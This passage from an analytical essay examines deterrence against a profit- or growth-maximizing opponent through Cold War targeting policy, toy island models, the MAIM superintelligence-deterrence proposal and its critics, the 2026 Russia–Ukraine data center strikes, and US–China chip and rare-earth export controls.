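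An earlier policy had threatened growth even more directly. Under guidance the Nixon administration issued in 1974, planners aimed to destroy 70% of the industry the Soviet Union would need to recover after a war. For an economy growing at 0.03 a year, the setback time for a 70% loss is 40 years. Directive 59 put more weight on industry that could support the fighting and less on industry needed for recovery.

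The strategy treated Soviet leaders as something like growth maximizers, but this was partly guesswork. They had lived through a war that killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, and they had reasons besides industrial output to avoid another. We also can't tell how much the change of targets deterred them, since the Soviet Union did not attack the United States before or after 1980. And many of the command posts and factories were in or near cities, so the old threat to the population remained.

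Soviet alarm is easier to document. In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for launching a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed the leadership. The directive probably contributed less to these fears than new American missiles did, especially the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. But the directive probably made accurate missiles more frightening, because it announced that the United States would aim at command posts and missile silos.

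### Punishing an opponent or disarming it

Someone who threatens punishment is telling an opponent that it will regret doing something, whereas someone who plans to disarm an opponent means to remove its ability to fight, whatever it has done. The opponent can often tell which it faces from what would be attacked. Destroying a government's missiles disarms it even if its cities are untouched, while destroying a city punishes it but leaves its missiles intact.

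Punishing a growth maximizer is much harder to separate from disarming it, because its capital is both what it values and what it fights with. A power station adds to its wealth and also runs its weapons factories. If people prepare to destroy the power station as a punishment, the growth maximizer sees the same preparations it would see before a disarming attack, so it may decide to attack first.

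Suppose the islanders can destroy 60 of the growth maximizer's 100 units of capital. The maximizer could spend 10 on a surprise attack on their boats, after which they could destroy only 20, so it would have at least 70 left. If it waits, it has 100 if the islanders never attack and 40 if they do. Ignoring anything it could take from them, it does better by attacking first if it thinks they are more than 50% likely to attack anyway.

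A more destructive weapon makes this worse. If the islanders could destroy 90, but only 20 after a surprise attack, the maximizer should attack first if it thinks the chance that they will attack is above one third. The islanders also can't extract more than 30 with either weapon, because the maximizer would rather attack than give up more. They would do better to keep the less destructive weapon and hide their boats. If they could then destroy 55 even after a surprise attack, attacking first would leave the maximizer with 35, so it would do better to wait, even if it were sure they would strike.

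The islanders face the same calculation. If they expect a surprise attack on their boats, they have a reason to use the boats while they can, and the maximizer knows this. Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can start a war that neither side wants, even when one side is an indifferent growth maximizer.

Threats against human-centered parties have less of this side effect. The old town in the valley is not a weapon, so the inhabitants can see that flooding it would leave them just as able to wreck the turbines. Opponents of a growth maximizer who wanted to threaten it as safely would have to target capital that it values but can't soon fight with, such as unmined ore or half-built factories. Or they could threaten to withhold something it needs to grow, which would harm it slowly and leave its existing forces intact.

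### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence for the race to build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building a superintelligent AI would put its rivals' survival at risk. If the state kept control of the AI, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI might kill everyone. The rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it finish. Each state can foresee this, so it has reason not to bid for dominance. The researchers think this is already the default situation, because a large AI project is much easier to disable than to protect. They expect a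 standoff that would postpone superintelligence while states worked out how to verify each other's promises.

To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear what would provoke them and how far they would go, to build data centers away from cities, and to accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centers. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their own defenses so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles. This is close to Baumann's idea of preventing extortion by keeping everyone vulnerable.

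A state that wants a monopoly on power resembles a share maximizer, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe states in general as trying to preserve their relative power. But the states in their argument also fear an AI that kills their people. A share maximizer would fear a runaway AI only because the AI might take its resources. The prospect of harm to people from a reckless race would therefore frighten it less than it would frighten those states, though the threat of losing its project would frighten it just as much.

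### Objections to MAIM

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that a state can't threaten to stop a project at the right moment if it doesn't know how far the project has got. Governments can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Work on superintelligence may also be spread over many laboratories and advance in sudden jumps. The spying that MAIM relies on could cause a crisis or help a rival catch up.

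A government could make a dangerous mistake either by attacking a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service or by missing a real breakthrough. The AI Frontiers essay warns that two governments in this position could each decide to strike first because each expects the other to attack as soon as it becomes suspicious. In the islanders' example, poor information has the same effect when it makes the maximizer think the islanders are more likely to attack anyway.

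The red line, the point at which a rival would act, is also hard to draw. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast it with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. AI improves gradually, and a state can advance in small steps, each seemingly too minor to justify an attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responds that this would leave almost no margin for error, since it is about the last point at which anyone could react. The essay also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of attack is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not be able to tell when to carry out the threat.

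Even a state that saw the line crossed might not dare to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival could deter the attack with threats of its own. In 2018, for example, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI programs, and both programs continued more slowly. A share maximizer loses nothing from such a delay if its rival is slowed equally, but the delay can be ruinous if the rival isn't.

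Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation object that the threat gives a state little incentive to comply. The state loses its project whether it gives in and stops or defies the threat and is forced to stop, so it may as well carry on and hope the threat fails.

Suppose finishing the project would be worth 100 to a risk-neutral state, and continuing costs 5. If its rivals threaten only to disable the project, the state will continue unless it thinks they have more than a 95% chance of succeeding. If they would also destroy other assets worth 20 whenever they disabled the project, that threshold falls to about 79%. Adding a punishment therefore makes the threat more effective, but MIRI warns that it also makes escalation more likely. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips, which governments can monitor more easily and where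 the target has less to gain by defying them.

### The September 2025 reply

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that many of the objections are really about racing to superintelligence. Rivals would be frightened and poorly informed with or without MAIM, and some might start a preventive war. They argue that clear warnings and inspections would make the situation safer.

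They defend automated AI research as a useful red line, since under most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by talking to each other.

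Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the demand that MAIM work like nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. Under MAIM, states disable a project because they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. It doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who did it. As for RAND's objection, they think the threats would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

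The point about retaliation answers the comparison with nuclear weapons, but it also turns the threat into a plan to disarm the opponent. A government that expects rivals to disable its project has reason to hide the project, hurry it, or attack them first. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example is American action against Iran's nuclear program. An attacker may still suffer retaliation, even if its own strategy doesn't depend on retaliating. Five months after they wrote, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran's retaliation included the strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers.

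Their answer to RAND would be weaker against an actual growth maximizer. Making it spend on protection does slow its growth, but opponents who know that it wants everything it can get learn little from its refusal to negotiate.

### Strikes on data centers in Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers in the autumn of 2026. Russia's Defense Ministry reported hits on data centers in Kyiv on September 11, according to CNews' *Российские войска поразили пункты управления и дата-центры Украины* (2026), and the attacks intensified later that month. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two strikes in Kyiv. On September 25, Russian forces damaged a data center of the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit one of Cosmonova's, which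 had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. The Russian ministry said data centers processed intelligence for the Ukrainian military.

Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that by October 8, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies. That day, Ukrainian drones struck a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company. "We hit back," President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists. Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure vital to large Russian businesses for months, but that campaign had not previously included their data centers (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*).

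Four more strikes followed within ten days. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir, a data center belonging to the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and one in St. Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte. Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers, but it lost three in four days. The strikes disrupted banking, online shopping and ride-hailing, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings.

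The damage was serious but mostly temporary. The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November 11, most services were working again, though the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had recovered about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

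Some of the hardware may take longer to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that Yandex's three supercomputers, all at the sites Ukraine struck, used American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily buy. A growth maximizer that needed chips from its enemies would have the same problem, however much money it had.

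The retaliation did not stop the Russian strikes. The night after Ukraine hit the VKontakte site, Russia attacked a Datagroup data center in Kyiv, according to the state agency РИА Новости's *Российские военные ударили по дата-центру в Киеве* (2026). RT's *ВС России за октябрь поразили пять дата-центров на Украине* (2026) puts the total for October at five. AiF's *ВС РФ поразили серверные помещения ЦОД и объекты НПЗ на Украине* (2026) reports that Russia hit MKM Telecom's servers in November, and Парламентская газета's *Армия России нанесла удар по дата-центру в Киевской области* (2026) reports a strike on a data center near Kyiv on December 3. Russia might have attacked more often without the retaliation, but if Ukraine hoped to end the attacks on its data centers, it had not succeeded by early December.

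This happened even though the exchange did harm. 24 Канал's *Болючіші для Росії* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Zelensky argued that the exchange hurt Russia more because its systems were more centralized. Ukraine had too little air defense to protect large sites, so it had spread out its infrastructure. It also kept copies of critical data in allied countries, while Russia requires companies to store data domestically. Ukraine was the weaker side, but it had made itself harder to hurt than Russia. The UAE later planned a similar kind of dispersal for its AI campus.

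Zelensky also said that Ukraine struck data centers only after Russian attacks, which implies an offer to stop if Russia did. But the offer was worth little to Russia in the middle of a war. Ukraine was also attacking Russian oil refineries and warehouses, and would presumably have continued. If Russia had left Ukrainian data centers alone, it would have given up what it considered a military target and protected only a small part of its own economy.

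Neither government is a growth maximizer. Russia's leaders are counting on AI to raise productivity and make up for a shortage of workers, so damage to data centers threatens growth they want. But they have accepted heavy economic losses to continue the war, which a stock maximizer would do only if it expected to gain more than it lost.

Ukraine's position is closer to that of the human-centered party. When Zelensky confirmed the Sasovo strike, he also spoke of Russian attacks on the Ukrainian towns of Pryluky and Kramatorsk that had killed about 60 people, including children. He promised a response but said that Ukraine would never target children. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo. Ukraine can answer attacks on people by destroying capital, which Russia can eventually rebuild.

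### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China put pressure on each other's growth in 2025 without destroying anything. American companies design the best AI chips, and the United States and its allies make much of the equipment that produces them. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other machines. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip supply chains as a weakness too, because powerful states could block them for months or years.

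In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China to hold back China's military and AI industry, rather than to threaten it. China could not regain access to the chips by changing any particular policy, so it had no reason to concede anything. The controls became useful for bargaining only when the United States showed that it was willing to relax some of them.

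In April 2025, President Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a car plant in Chicago for a week. Meanwhile, the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and later restricted chip-design software.

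The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, so China could threaten whole industries by withholding them while giving up little revenue. Blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China cost the United States more, since Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion.

The two governments agreed on a truce in Geneva in May, but each soon accused the other of breaking it. After talks in London in June, China issued more licenses, and the United States lifted the restrictions on software and said it would allow sales of the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to the magnet agreement. But in late September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist. On October 9, China announced much wider controls, which would have covered even foreign products containing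 small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

Trump and President Xi Jinping reached another truce in South Korea on October 30. China suspended its October controls, and the United States suspended the ownership rule and cut some tariffs. Both suspensions were to last a year, until around November 10, 2026, unless the governments renewed them. China still required licenses for the seven rare earths it had listed in April, and the United States still refused to sell China its best chips. In December, however, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20.

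In this case, retaliation did bring restraint. Within three weeks of China's October rare-earth controls, the United States agreed to suspend for a year the rule that had prompted them. The two countries were also negotiating other parts of their trade dispute, including tariffs and Chinese purchases of soybeans, so the controls can't fully explain the suspension. But few observers doubted that they had strengthened China's bargaining position.

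Of these cases, this one looks the most like a bargain between growth maximizers. Each government controlled something the other needed to grow, and the United States wanted to keep a lead in AI, as we would expect of a share maximizer. Both governments also had to consider workers and voters, who would feel a shortage long before it much affected national power.

The leverage may not last, because using it encourages the target to find a substitute. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Even after the United States had agreed to sell the H20, China discouraged its companies from buying it, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. A growth maximizer would also look for substitutes and might find them faster.

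### Three conditions

To win a concession by threatening a target's growth, the threatener must be able to damage something the target values. It must also be able to strike back after an attack, or the target may prefer attacking to conceding. And the target must believe that it will be spared if it concedes.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the islanders have hidden their boats and can destroy 60 of the growth maximizer's capital. Suppose also that it thinks they are 90% likely to attack if it refuses their demand and 10% likely to attack if it yields. It will then concede up to 48 (80% of 60). If it instead thinks they are 70% likely to attack even if it yields, it will concede at most 12 (20% of 60), so the islanders lose three-quarters of their leverage even though they can still do the same damage.

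| | Asset within reach | Threatener can strike back after an attack | Target expects yielding to spare it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countervailing strategy | Yes | Yes, with missiles on submarines | Uncertain | No nuclear war, but the strategy's effect is unknown |
| MAIM | Probably, while data centers remain large and visible | Uncertain | Doubtful, since yielding also ends the project | Untested |
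| Russia and Ukraine | Yes, especially in Russia | Yes, on both sides | Only in part, since the war would go on | Strikes continued |
| Chips and rare earths | Yes, until the target finds substitutes | Yes, on both sides | Partly, after earlier deals had broken down | One-year truce |

Russia and Ukraine could both reach valuable targets and keep striking after losses, and so could the United States and China. Among these conditions, the two cases differ most clearly in what the target could expect if it gave way. The United States could see within weeks whether the rare earths were arriving, and China could stop them again if the Americans went back on the deal. Russia had no comparable way to protect its economy by sparing Ukrainian data centers. But this compares one trade dispute with one war, and wars are harder to stop for many other reasons.

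A growth maximizer may be especially hard to reassure. If people expect it to threaten them again as soon as it has grown, they have a reason to destroy its capital even after it backs down, and it can foresee this. A promise not to attack is more believable if people would lose something by breaking it. The inhabitants of the valley might therefore do better to threaten to stop selling the mining company food and electricity than to threaten its turbines. They need the money, so the company would know that they would want to start selling again once it left the dam alone.
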